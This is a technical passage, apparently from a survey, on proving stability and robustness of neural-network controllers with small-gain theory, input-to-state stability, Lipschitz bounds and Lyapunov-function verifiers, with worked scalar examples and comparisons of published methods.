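The bound is exact for r = −Ly, so no tighter bound can be derived from L alone. It can still be far too conservative for a particular network.

Each assumption has a price if it fails.

If the plant's growth factor can lie anywhere between 1.1 and 1.3, the linear part no longer cancels it exactly. The bound becomes |x[t+1]| ≤ (0.1 + L)|x[t]|, so L must be below 0.9 to guarantee stability.

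If the action's magnitude is limited to 1, the proof holds only for states where the policy's output stays within that limit. The output's magnitude is at most (1.2 + L)|x|, so for L = 0.5 stability is guaranteed for x between about −0.59 and 0.59. The true region of attraction may be much larger.

Zero output at the target, r(0) = 0, keeps the equilibrium there. If r(0) = c, the equilibrium moves by up to |c|/(1 − L), but any two runs still approach each other because the distance between them shrinks by the factor L at every step.

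Comparing two trajectories doesn't require knowing where the equilibrium is. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* for linear plants with deep networks, because the constant terms in a network's layers can shift or remove the equilibrium. They note that in general loops, trajectories that approach each other need not settle at a common point. Proving that they do requires a further assumption, which guarantees that at least one trajectory converges.

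The same paper describes a trade-off between computation and information. A small-gain test needs little computation even for very deep networks, since it reduces the whole network to a single number, but it loses the information about how plant and network interact. Methods that describe every neuron keep this information but need too much computation for large networks. The paper's own conditions fall between these two approaches. Their size depends only on the widths of the last two layers, and they include the small-gain test for pairs of runs as a special case.

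*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) also uses a linear gain plus a neural term. For linear plants and networks without constant terms, it gives conditions under which every state converges exponentially to the equilibrium. Checking a finished controller is a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably, but searching for the controller and its stability proof together is not convex.

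### Input-to-state stability

Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, applies input-to-state stability to the case relevant to FGSM, where the disturbance is an error e in the measured state and the policy computes π(x + e). A closed loop with this property has a bounded response to every bounded attack on the readings and is globally asymptotically stable once the attack stops.

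The scalar loop with a residual has this property. Its bound is

|x[t]| ≤ Lᵗ|x₀| + (1.2 + L)ε/(1 − L),

which has the required form.

For complicated loops nobody can solve for x[t], so engineers look for a version of the Lyapunov function that allows for disturbances. In continuous time, the function V must satisfy

rate of change of V ≤ −α(V) + ξ(largest disturbance),

where α and ξ are zero at zero and increase from there, α without limit. V therefore falls whenever it is large compared with the disturbance. In the scalar example, V = |x| changes by at most −(1 − L)V + (1.2 + L)ε per step, which is the discrete-time counterpart.

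Sontag and Wang proved in 1995 that a continuous-time system is input-to-state stable if and only if it has an ISS-Lyapunov function. Mironchenko's statement of the theorem requires the dynamics to be Lipschitz continuous on bounded regions and zero to be an equilibrium when the disturbance is zero. Every input-to-state stable system that meets these conditions therefore has such a function, but the theorem does not help to find it, and no general method exists for nonlinear systems.

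A second theorem by Sontag and Wang, from 1996, splits the property into parts that are easier to compare with an attack test. A system is input-to-state stable exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Solutions exist for all time.
- Small initial states and small disturbances cause only small deviations.
- From every initial state, under every bounded disturbance, the state comes arbitrarily close at some time to a region around zero whose size depends on the disturbance.

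Attack tests tend to miss the condition on small deviations, because a tester who accepts any deviation below a fixed limit does not check whether deviations shrink as the attack gets smaller.

#### Errors in proportion to the state

The Lyapunov inequality also shows that a loop can converge despite errors that never stop, if they shrink as the state does. In the scalar example with L = 0.5, the state shrinks at every step as long as

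1.7|e| < 0.5|x|,

so the reading may be wrong by up to 29% of the state's distance from zero. Mironchenko describes an application of this idea to digital controllers that do not measure continuously. The controller keeps using an old measurement until its error reaches a chosen fraction of what the loop tolerates, then takes a new one. An FGSM attack with a fixed budget differs because ε stays the same near the equilibrium, where it exceeds any fraction of the state.

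#### Nonlinear gains

Jiang, Teel and Praly proved a general small-gain theorem for input-to-state stable systems in 1994. It replaces the numbers G and γ with functions, since a nonlinear system can amplify large signals more than small ones. Both parts of the loop must be input-to-state stable, and a signal of any size must return smaller, by some margin, after one trip round the loop.

Stability of the separate parts is not enough. Mironchenko gives the example

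dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂x₁²
dx₂/dt = −x₂

Each variable converges to zero if the other is held at zero. When both are nonzero, x₁ can diverge even though x₂ always decays. Starting from x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1, x₁ becomes infinite after about 0.11 time units. The missing condition is that x₁ stays bounded for every bounded x₂.

Many real controllers also cannot achieve input-to-state stability for all states. If the action cannot exceed 1 in magnitude, no policy can bring the plant x[t+1] = 1.2x[t] + u[t] back to the origin from x = 6, so no policy makes this loop globally input-to-state stable. Proofs for such plants must be limited to a region of states and a maximum disturbance size.

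### A certificate for persistent attacks

Wang and colleagues developed a certificate for this kind of limited claim. Their method uses software that verifies a network in isolation and extends the result to the closed loop. The certificate assumes that the plant is linear, that the run starts at zero, and that the attacker can perturb the readings at every step indefinitely. The algorithm searches for a box that the readings never leave.

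1. Choose a trial box of readings, |y| ≤ y_ref, starting with y_ref = 0.
2. Split the policy into a stabilising linear part and a residual, and use a network verifier to compute an upper bound on the residual for every reading in the box.
3. Add up the absolute values of the stabilised plant's impulse responses. Multiply these sums by the largest perturbation and the largest residual to get upper bounds on the state and the reading.
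4. If the bound on the state or the action exceeds the user's limit, stop without a certificate.
5. If the new bound on the reading fits inside the trial box, the certificate is complete. Otherwise, use a box slightly larger than the new bound and repeat.

The proof uses induction. The first reading contains only the perturbation, so it lies in the box. If every reading so far lies in the box, the verifier's bound applies to every residual so far, and the bound on the plant then implies that the next reading lies in the box too. Every reading therefore lies in the box, so the guarantee holds for all time.

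For example, the policy with the ripple has the linear part −0.7y and the residual 0.02 sin(50y), and the stabilised plant has a factor of 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm takes three passes.

| Pass | Trial box for the reading | Bound on the residual | New bound on the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Subtracting the sensor error of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.18 on the state. The small-gain theorem cannot certify this loop, because the residual has slope 1 at zero and the stabilised plant has a peak gain of 2, so their product is 2, and the theorem requires it to be below 1. The box method succeeds because it relies only on the ripple never exceeding 0.02, however steep it is.

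#### Results on the cart-pole

On the cart-pole, the small-gain baseline could certify errors of at most 0.014 degrees in the angle reading, however much deviation the user allowed, because its conditions fail for larger errors. When the user allowed a deviation of 0.7 degrees, the box method certified errors 5.3 times as large.

The comparison is biased towards the baseline. Wang and colleagues knew of no method that gave a tight upper bound on the residual's local Lipschitz constant, so they estimated it from samples. Such an estimate can be too low but never too high, so the baseline figure is not a valid safety guarantee. They also proved that the conditions for a box hold whenever the small-gain conditions do.

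An attack and a certificate together bound the worst case from below and above. For an error of 0.07 degrees, the designed attack tilted the pole by 0.44 degrees, and the certificate shows that no attack can tilt it by more than 0.7 degrees. Both figures apply to the linearised plant. The certificate would cover the real pendulum only if the difference between the pendulum and the linear model fell within the certificate's allowance for model error.

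Wang and colleagues tested this allowance for model error by learning the plant's model from short random runs. They refitted the model to 100 resampled datasets and used the largest differences as the error bound. With 100 runs of 30 steps, the certified region came close to the one for the true linearised model. The error bound held with high probability in their experiments, so the certificate is weaker than one based on a proven bound.

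#### Boundedness without stability

Wang and colleagues stress that their certificate proves boundedness, not stability. The ripple example has a certificate for every ε, yet its equilibrium is unstable, so the state does not return to zero when the attack stops. The certified bound on the state, 1.4ε + 0.04 at the budgets considered here, does not shrink to zero with ε, whereas the bound for an input-to-state stable loop would.

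They argue that the difference hardly matters under a persistent attack, because even a stable loop then keeps deviating from its target. That is reasonable if the attack never ends and the certified deviation is acceptable. The difference matters more if the attack is occasional and the operator expects the system to return to its target afterwards.

Because the certificate does not require stability, it also works for policies that round their output to a few levels, such as those for a motor with fixed settings. The output of these policies jumps, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant, and the closed loop may have no stable equilibrium. If it has none, asymptotic stability cannot be proved, but a guarantee that the pole never tilts by more than a degree can still be true and useful.

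For smooth policies, Wang and colleagues separately check the eigenvalues of the loop's linear approximation at the equilibrium. If all of them have magnitude below 1, the equilibrium is locally asymptotically stable. Even combined with a box that the state cannot leave, this check doesn't prove that every state in the box converges, since a state could remain there without ever coming close enough to the equilibrium.

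### Policies with a built-in Lipschitz bound

The small-gain and residual arguments need an upper bound on the policy's sensitivity. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so engineers either compute an upper bound after training or choose an architecture that enforces one.

The simplest bound on a network's amplification is the product of its layers' largest amplification factors. It holds for common activation functions but is often very loose, because the input that one layer amplifies most may not produce the output that the next layer amplifies most. If each of five layers amplifies by up to 2, the bound is 32, even if the network never amplifies any input that much.

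*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compared architectures that guarantee a chosen Lipschitz bound γ throughout training. On a pendulum that has to swing up and balance, a policy with γ = 4 earned almost the same reward as an unconstrained one (−157 against −153). Under an attack of length 0.11 or a delay of 0.1 seconds, the bounded policy could keep the pendulum upright, with minor oscillations under attack, but the unconstrained policy could not. The attack optimised the whole trajectory in four windows of 50 samples, so it was much stronger than FGSM applied at each step.

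A tighter limit did not always improve performance, which suffered at γ = 3. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the sharp switches in the optimal swing-up policy, which very smooth networks cannot reproduce.

The choice of architecture mattered as much as the bound γ. On the game Pong, two designs with loose bounds never produced a winning policy when γ was 20 or less. A tighter design, the Sandwich layer, could win with γ = 10 and resisted far more noise than an ordinary network. A loose bound forces the network to be much less sensitive than γ allows, so it cannot react strongly enough to its inputs.

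These experiments measured performance under attack and did not prove closed-loop stability. The upright pendulum is unstable, so γ = 4 cannot be used directly in a small-gain test.

#### A quadcopter with a bounded residual

Gu and Kumar (2024), in *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter*, proved stability for a quadcopter with a conventional controller that stabilises the linearised system and a neural network that adds a correction. They first calculated the largest Lipschitz constant the network could have for a single Lyapunov function to prove stability despite errors of up to 5% in thrust and torque. This limit was 1.2613, for a region that includes positions up to 1.89 metres from the target and tilts of up to about 14 degrees.

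They then trained the network with PPO and computed an upper bound of 3.1519 on its Lipschitz constant, which was too large for the proof. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 0.4 reduced the bound to 1.2608, just under the limit, and made every correction 60% smaller without changing its direction. In simulation, the quadcopter still reached its target faster with the scaled network than with the conventional controller alone.

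The proof depended on a tight upper bound. For one network, an older method that uses a different norm and multiplies the layers' largest row sums gave 2,920, while the better estimate was 1.2608. With a bound of 2,920, Gu and Kumar would have had to shrink the network's output to almost nothing to satisfy the limit.

The guarantee covers convergence to a fixed target and errors in thrust and torque. It does not cover an attacker who changes the readings, because the analysis assumes that both controllers receive the exact state.

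#### From sample points to a whole region

A Lipschitz bound can also extend the results of a finite test to every state between the test points. Suppose a network imitates a controller with error e at a test point, and the difference between their outputs has Lipschitz constant L. The error at a distance d from that point is then at most e + Ld. If the test points are close enough together, this limits the error everywhere between them.

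*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* uses the network's Lipschitz continuity to prove the error bound that its stability guarantee requires. The method applies to any network that is Lipschitz continuous on the region in question. The number of test points in a simple grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method suits small systems best.

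In the scalar loop, if the original policy is −1.2y and the network's error r(y) is at most e in size, the next state is also at most e in size. The state stays near zero but need not converge to it. To guarantee convergence, the error bound must shrink to zero at the equilibrium, as in |r(y)| ≤ L|y| with L below 1.

### Lyapunov functions built from Lipschitz networks

For nonlinear plants, a single gain is often too crude for a useful proof. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train two Lipschitz-bounded networks together, one for the policy and one for the Lyapunov function V. The disturbance acting on the plant has a known size limit, which may depend on the state.

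The proof requires V to decrease under every permitted disturbance at every state in the region that is at least μ from the equilibrium. The ball of radius μ around the equilibrium must also lie inside a set V(x) ≤ c that fits within the region. This set is then forward invariant, and every run that starts close enough to the equilibrium ends up within a fixed distance of it. Wei and colleagues prove asymptotic stability only for the case without disturbances, with μ = 0.

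Bounding the networks' Lipschitz constants helps to verify these conditions because it limits how fast V can change from one state to another. A calculation at the centre of a small block of states then gives a useful bound for the whole block. A branch-and-bound search splits the region into blocks until it has checked all of them.

On an inverted pendulum with a disturbing torque and friction, the verified invariant set covered 72% to 75% of the state space that Wei and colleagues considered, compared with 23% for a linear quadratic regulator and 29% for an earlier neural method. Because μ was 0.3, the proof does not establish what happens very close to the upright position.

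Verification time rises steeply with the number of state variables. On a graphics processor, checking that V falls took less than a second for the pendulum, which has two, about 8 minutes for a planar quadrotor, which has six, and 9.5 hours for a robot arm, which has eight.

As in the quadcopter study, the disturbance acts on the plant rather than on the readings, but the policy's Lipschitz constant can be used to convert a bound on one into a bound on the other. If the constant is γ, a reading error of length e changes the action by at most γe. On the pendulum, the disturbing torque adds directly to the action, so a proof that covers any disturbing torque up to 0.1 also covers reading errors up to 0.1/γ when no other disturbance is present. If γ were 10, the limit would be 0.01. Here a certified bound on the policy's sensitivity does contribute to a proof about the attacked loop, because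 the bound limits the change in torque and the Lyapunov function covers torque changes of that size.

The proof also requires a reliable plant model. Wei and colleagues allow for model error by treating it as part of the disturbance, but they need a rigorous bound on that error. If the bound holds only with high probability, the guarantee also holds only with high probability.

### Why FGSM cannot supply the bounds

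All these proofs need an upper bound on the worst case, but FGSM, like any attack, gives only a lower bound. Barbara and colleagues make the same distinction for Lipschitz constants, which they bound from below by searching for damaging perturbations and from above through the architecture.

Using the lower bound in place of the upper one can produce a false proof. Take the policy

u = −1.2y + 0.03 sin(50y)

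and suppose that a tester estimates the residual's slope L with FGSM and ε = 0.1. The attack moves the reading by 0.1. The residual always lies between −0.03 and 0.03, so it changes by at most 0.06, and the estimate of L can never exceed 0.6. With L = 0.6, the residual argument would show that the state shrinks by at least 40% per step. In fact the residual's slope at zero is 1.5. The state grows by about 50% per step near the equilibrium and settles about 0.03 to one side of it.

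A stronger attack with the same step length would not help, because no change of 0.1 in the reading can give a slope estimate above 0.6. Reducing the budget to ε = 0.001 raises the estimate at y = 0 to 1.5. But that test could also miss a narrower ripple elsewhere, and the tester cannot know which budget is small enough.

FGSM measures the gain of a linear residual exactly. But if the plant is also linear, the whole loop is linear, and its eigenvalues directly determine whether it is stable.

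The norms may not match either. Many certified bounds limit the Euclidean length of the change in the action relative to that of the perturbation, while FGSM limits each coordinate of the perturbation. For an Atari policy with 28,224 inputs, a perturbation of ε in every coordinate has length 168ε, so the certified bound on its effect is 168 times as large as for a perturbation of length ε.

Lower bounds from attacks can help in the search for a proof. If an attack changes the scalar loop's residual by more than it changes the reading, L exceeds 1 and the residual argument cannot work with that linear gain. The tester can then try a different split or retrain the network before starting a computationally heavy verification. Barbara and colleagues also divide the lower bound found by an attack by the certified upper bound. A ratio close to 1 means the certificate is nearly as good as it can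 be. A small ratio can mean the certificate is loose or the attack is weak.

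## Proving stability with Lyapunov functions and verifiers

A Lyapunov function V proves stability if it decreases at every step from every state in a region. The region contains infinitely many states, so simulating some of them cannot prove that V decreases from all of them. Software can check them all at once by computing bounds that hold over whole sets of states.

### Conditions on a sublevel set

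A sublevel set of V contains the states where V is below some level ρ. Engineers choose a box B around the equilibrium, with one range for each state variable, and define

S = {x in B : V(x) < ρ}.

Every state in S converges to the equilibrium if three conditions hold.

- Positivity: V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere in S.
- Decrease: V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, with a fixed κ > 0.
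- Invariance: g(x) lies in B for every x in S.

The decrease condition keeps V below ρ at the next step, and the invariance condition keeps the state in the box, so the next state is also in S. Without invariance, the state could leave the box for a point with lower V, where the verifier has not checked the decrease condition.

Positivity can hold by design. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use either a quadratic function or

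V(x) = |N(x) − N(0)| + ‖(aI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

where N is a neural network, R is a matrix that training adjusts, I is the identity matrix and a is a small positive number. The first term is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere except at zero.

Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in the box, then took the largest sublevel set that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues require V to decrease only where it is below ρ, and they let S touch the sides of the box. In their example, the closed loop multiplies each of two state variables by 0.9, V is the sum of their squares, and the box B is the square from −1 to 1 in each variable. The new conditions certify the whole square, while the older ones certify only the disc inside it, which covers 79% of the area. With six variables, the corresponding ball would fill only 8% of the cube.

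### Sector bounds for neurons

One way to check the decrease condition is to replace each neuron with a simple bound on its behaviour. A neuron computes w = φ(v), where v is a weighted sum of its inputs and φ is the activation function. The function lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph stays between the lines through the origin with slopes α and β. In symbols,

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0.

Two common activation functions, tanh and ReLU (which outputs its input v if v is positive and zero otherwise), lie in the sector [0, 1]. If v stays between −r and r, tanh also lies in the narrower sector [tanh(r)/r, 1].

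Suppose that a single tanh neuron controls the one-variable plant, with u = −1.2 tanh(x). Writing w for tanh(x), the next state is 1.2(x − w). For x between −3 and 3, the sector bound gives (w − 0.33x)(x − w) ≥ 0. With V = x², the change in V over one step is

1.44(x − w)² − x².

Adding twice the sector term, which is never negative, gives an upper bound on this change:

1.44(x − w)² − x² + 2(w − 0.33x)(x − w) = −0.22x² − 0.22xw − 0.56w².

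The right-hand side is negative unless x and w are both zero. V therefore falls at every state between −3 and 3 except zero, and all these states converge.

For a larger network, a solver has to find a quadratic V and a multiplier for each neuron, like the factor 2 above. The coefficients of the final expression form a matrix that depends linearly on these unknowns, so requiring the expression to be negative is a linear matrix inequality, which computers can solve reliably.

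The choice of range involves a trade-off.

| Range of x | Sector of tanh | Largest growth factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | [0.762, 1] | 0.29 |
| −3 to 3 | [0.332, 1] | 0.80 |
| −5 to 5 | [0.200, 1] | 0.96 |
| −7 to 7 | [0.143, 1] | 1.03 |
| Unlimited | [0, 1] | 1.20 |

A wider range covers more starting states but loosens the sector. Here the proof works for ranges up to almost 6, which is where the true region of attraction ends.

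#### Deep networks and uncertain plants

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) extended this argument to deep networks in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. They choose a range for the inputs to the first layer's neurons and use interval arithmetic to compute the ranges in later layers, which gives every neuron its own sector. A second matrix inequality ensures that the first layer's inputs stay within the chosen range for every state in the certified ellipsoid. Their first theorem proves asymptotic stability for linear plants.

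Their second theorem allows nonlinear or uncertain parts in the plant, as long as similar constraints describe them. For an inverted pendulum, they treated the difference between the angle and its sine as such a part. This difference lies in the sector [0, 0.087] for angles up to 0.73 radians, or about 42 degrees. The policy was trained with reinforcement learning and had two layers of 32 tanh neurons.

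They also certified a network of the same size that steers a car at 28 metres per second, allowing for a gain error of up to 10% in the steering command. Adding constraints that link each neuron's outputs at successive steps raised the determinant they use to measure the region's size from 320,000 to 1,100,000. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of that determinant, so it grew by a factor of about 1.9.

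#### ReLU neurons and implicit networks

A narrower range does not help with a ReLU neuron if the range extends to both sides of zero, because the sector remains [0, 1]. This causes trouble with unstable plants. Take the policy

u = −0.7φ(x) + 0.7φ(−x).

With ReLU neurons, the controller is exactly u = −0.7x, which halves the state of the one-variable plant at every step. But the sector bounds also allow both neurons to always output zero, in which case the plant diverges, so stability can't be proved from these bounds alone.

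*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* uses leaky ReLU neurons for the same plant, with a slope of 0.5 instead of 0 for negative inputs. Their sector is [0.5, 1], so the bounds allow only gains between 0.7 and 1.4, all of which stabilise the plant.

The paper's main example adds connections between the two neurons, so that each one's output depends on the other's at the same instant. The outputs η then solve an equation

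η = φ(Wη + Uy),

where the matrices W and U contain the weights. The solution is unique if the absolute weights in each row of W add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 0.5. The resulting certificate also bounds the controller's total cost, at 21% above the exact value. For networks with constant terms, the paper gives a version that compares each run with the equilibrium.

Quadratic constraints can also help design a controller. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses them to derive matrix inequalities for the design and states that the constraints make the results conservative.

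### Searching for a violating state

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, reverse the question and look for a state that violates the conditions. They work in continuous time, where V must have a negative rate of change. The search looks for a state x in the region with

‖x‖² ≥ c and (V(x) ≤ 0 or the rate of change of V ≥ 0),

where c is a tiny positive number that excludes a ball around the equilibrium. If no such state exists, the conditions hold everywhere else in the region.

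A satisfiability solver determines whether any values make a logical formula true. The solver here, dReal, handles formulas about real numbers that include functions such as tanh and sine. If dReal reports that no state violates the Lyapunov conditions, then none does. If it reports a violating state, that state is only guaranteed to violate a slightly stricter version of the conditions, so it may be a false alarm. False alarms can slow the search for a valid V, but they cannot lead to a false proof.

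Chang and colleagues train V and the policy on a set of sampled states, then use dReal to search for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. They add any violating state to the training set and repeat until dReal finds none. According to *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025), the certified regions were in some cases 600% larger than those of a linear quadratic regulator.

The neural network in this work mainly represents the Lyapunov function V, and Chang and colleagues note that the control law was almost always linear in practice. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses networks for both V and the policy, and checks them with mixed-integer programming, which divides the problem into many linear ones. Yang and colleagues point out that this method scales better than satisfiability solvers but requires a piecewise-linear approximation of the plant.

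### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The network verifier α,β-CROWN computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output for every input in a box. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines and carries the resulting linear bounds through the network. To check stability, it treats the policy, the plant and V as one computation whose input is the state.

If the bounds are tight enough to prove the conditions for the whole box, the check is complete. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and tries again on each part, where the straight lines fit more closely. This process, called branch and bound, continues until the verifier proves every part, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

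The tanh policy shows how this works, even with simpler bounds than those of α,β-CROWN. If 0 < a ≤ x ≤ b, the next state is at most 1.2(b − tanh(a)). The next state also cannot be negative, because x is larger than tanh(x). So if the upper bound is below a, V = x² falls at the next step from every x in the interval.

| Interval for x | Upper bound on the next state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2.69 | Not proved, split |
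| 1 to 2 | 1.49 | Not proved, split |
| 2 to 3 | 2.44 | Not proved, split |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.89 | Proved |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.31 | Proved |
| 2 to 2.5 | 1.84 | Proved |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2.42 | Proved |

The four short intervals cover 1 to 3, and the same calculation covers −3 to −1 by symmetry. Splitting never succeeds at zero, however, because the bound on any interval from 0 to b is 1.2b, and it would have to be below 0. Each split leaves another interval that touches zero.

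Verifiers often exclude a small region around the equilibrium for this reason. In this example, the sector bound can cover that region, since it proves that a state between −1 and 1 shrinks by at least 71% per step.

### State feedback and output feedback

Yang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to certify policies for discrete-time plants. They trained each policy together with its Lyapunov function V, using PGD to find states that violated the Lyapunov conditions, and ran the verifier only after training.

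| Plant | What the policy receives | Dimensions to verify | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | Full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | Six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The last two rows list the first formal stability guarantees for neural controllers with output feedback, where the policy receives only sensor readings. A second network, the observer, estimates the state from these readings, so V depends on both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles its input dimension. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses the same setup.

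The pendulum with only an angle sensor also had a weak motor. Its largest torque was a third of what gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum, so the motor could hold the pendulum still only within about 19 degrees of upright.

Verification was impossible on both quadrotor tasks under the older requirement that V decrease everywhere in the box, because PGD always found a violation. Even with the new conditions, the certified systems were small. The quadrotor policies had two layers of eight neurons, and the box for the lidar version extended 0.1 metres from the target height and 36 degrees from level flight.

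Yang and colleagues also tested their verifier on networks from DITL, an earlier method based on mixed-integer programming. Their verifier took 129 seconds for a cart-pole, compared with 448 seconds for DITL's own verifier, but was slightly slower than DITL's on a pendulum.

### Zubov's theorem and larger regions

A box that is too small limits the certified region, however good the policy is. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion*, let the box grow during training. They work in continuous time and train V to resemble a function from Zubov's theorem, which describes the region of attraction exactly:

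W(x) = tanh(a · total of ‖state‖ᵖ over the run that starts at x).

The total is an integral over all future time, and a and p are positive constants. W is below 1 if the run converges quickly enough to make the total finite, and 1 if the total is infinite. The boundary of the region of attraction is therefore where W reaches 1.

This determines which states to train on. In the cart-pole task, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so almost all random samples would have fallen outside it. Li and colleagues instead used gradient steps to collect some states where V was below a threshold just under 1 and others where V was close to 1. They also simulated runs from inside the estimated region and enlarged the box to include the furthest states that converging runs reached. A second training stage removed the remaining violations that PGD could find.

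The table compares the volumes of their regions, averaged over five training runs, with those of *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, the best earlier method on these systems.

| Plant | Dimensions | Earlier volume | New volume | Evidence for the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | Proof |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20 | 58 | Proof |
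| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | PGD found no violation |
| Ducted fan | 6 | – | 43,100 | PGD found no violation |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | – | 1.2 billion | Sampled runs converged |

Li and colleagues give the smallest improvement as a factor of 5, but their figures imply a factor of only 2.3 for the double integrator. The comparison is also imperfect because the earlier methods work in discrete time.

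The largest gains have the weakest evidence. On the planar quadrotor, 58 hours of computation proved only that runs starting in one sublevel set stay in it. Yang and colleagues had completed a full discrete-time proof in 1.1 hours, but for a much smaller region. In continuous time, the verifier must bound the product of V's gradient and the plant's rate of change, and linear bounds on products are loose.

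For the 12-dimensional quadrotor, more than a million sampled runs converged, but longer PGD searches often found states where V did not decrease. V was therefore not a valid Lyapunov function on the whole region, although the loop may still be stable there. If the starting states were drawn independently and uniformly, a million successes would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million starting states fail. That is strong evidence for ordinary use, but an attacker could search for the starting states that do fail.

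Where a proof was possible, α,β-CROWN was much faster than dReal. It took three to four seconds on each two-dimensional plant, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. On the cart-pole, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no result.

### Plants that change over time

A rocket becomes lighter as it burns fuel, so a single plant model does not describe the whole flight. *Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) lets both the policy and V depend on a measured parameter θ, such as the mass. V must fall for every permitted value of θ and every permitted rate of change of θ. The rate enters the condition linearly, so checking its extreme values is enough.

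The test systems were an inverted pendulum whose motor could lose up to 80% of its effectiveness, and a quadrotor with six state variables and varying forces along three axes. The quadrotor's policy received the forces as inputs, which assumes that the quadrotor can estimate them on board.

These controllers have no formal certificate. A million simulated runs converged for each plant, but all the runs in each test used the same pattern of parameter changes. PGD searches found violations of the decrease condition in about 1% of a million samples. Niloy and colleagues accepted this as passing, but a Lyapunov proof allows no violations.

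They explain that existing verifiers do not directly support their certified region, the set of states where V is at most ρ for every θ. A stricter condition would avoid this difficulty by requiring V to fall at every pair (x, θ) with V(x, θ) ≤ ρ. V would then stay below ρ on any run that starts in the region and remains in the box, however θ changes. The verifier would only have to treat θ and its rate of change as additional inputs.

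### What a certificate leaves open

#### The plant model

The proof applies only to the equations given to the verifier. For example, Yin and colleagues trained their steering policy on curved roads but certified it only for a straight one. A discrete-time proof also depends on how well the discrete model matches the continuous-time plant.

A Lyapunov proof can still hold despite some model error if V falls fast enough. Suppose the model predicts the next state with an error of at most e, and V has Lipschitz constant L. V can then be up to Le higher than predicted at the next state, so it still falls wherever the predicted fall is larger than Le. For example, if the model predicts that the state halves at each step, V = |x| and e = 0.01, then V falls at all states more than 0.02 from zero.

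In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) apply Lyapunov methods to plants with unknown equations. They train one network to model the plant and another to find the policy and V, then check the Lyapunov conditions with a satisfiability solver. Yang and colleagues note that this work covered only two-dimensional systems.

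#### The region around the equilibrium

The ball that Chang and colleagues exclude from their check can contain an unstable equilibrium, though they argue that states inside it are physically insignificant. For example, the one-variable policy with a ripple, u = −0.7y + 0.02 sin(50y), passes any check that excludes states within 0.04 of zero, but the state never settles at zero.

Li and colleagues exclude a sublevel set of V instead of a ball or a box. They prove that every run from the certified region enters this set in finite time and then stays in it. This guarantee is useful if the set is small, but proving convergence to the equilibrium requires a separate argument inside the set.

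The target state may not be an equilibrium, even though the proof assumes it is. Li and colleagues found that the published code for one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a vehicle following a curved path, forces the steering command to zero at the target. The vehicle needs a nonzero command to stay on the path, so the target is not an equilibrium and the guarantee is unsound. In policies published with another method, the command at the target was 0.37, but the plant needed a command of 0 to stay there.

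#### The verification code

A coding mistake can also leave part of the region unchecked. DITL's code was meant to exclude states whose largest coordinate was below 0.1. For one six-dimensional aircraft model, it used the smallest coordinate instead, so it skipped every state with at least one coordinate near zero. Yang and colleagues found the error when they reproduced the results. After DITL's developers corrected the code, training on that aircraft no longer succeeded.

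#### Dimensions and cameras

The number of boxes a verifier may have to check grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the number of points in a test grid. Branch and bound splits boxes only where necessary, but Yang and colleagues still reached only eight dimensions. They leave images and point clouds for future work.

Cameras also lack the exact sensor formula that a verifier needs. For lidar above flat ground, that formula is simple geometry. A proof based on an approximate image model would hold only for images that the model can produce.

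### Nominal stability and stability under attack

A proof of nominal stability assumes that the policy receives the correct readings. Its decrease condition for a policy that receives the state is

V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S.

To cover every observation attack within the budget ε, the condition must also hold for every perturbation:

V(f(x, π(x + δ))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S with V(x) ≥ c, and every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

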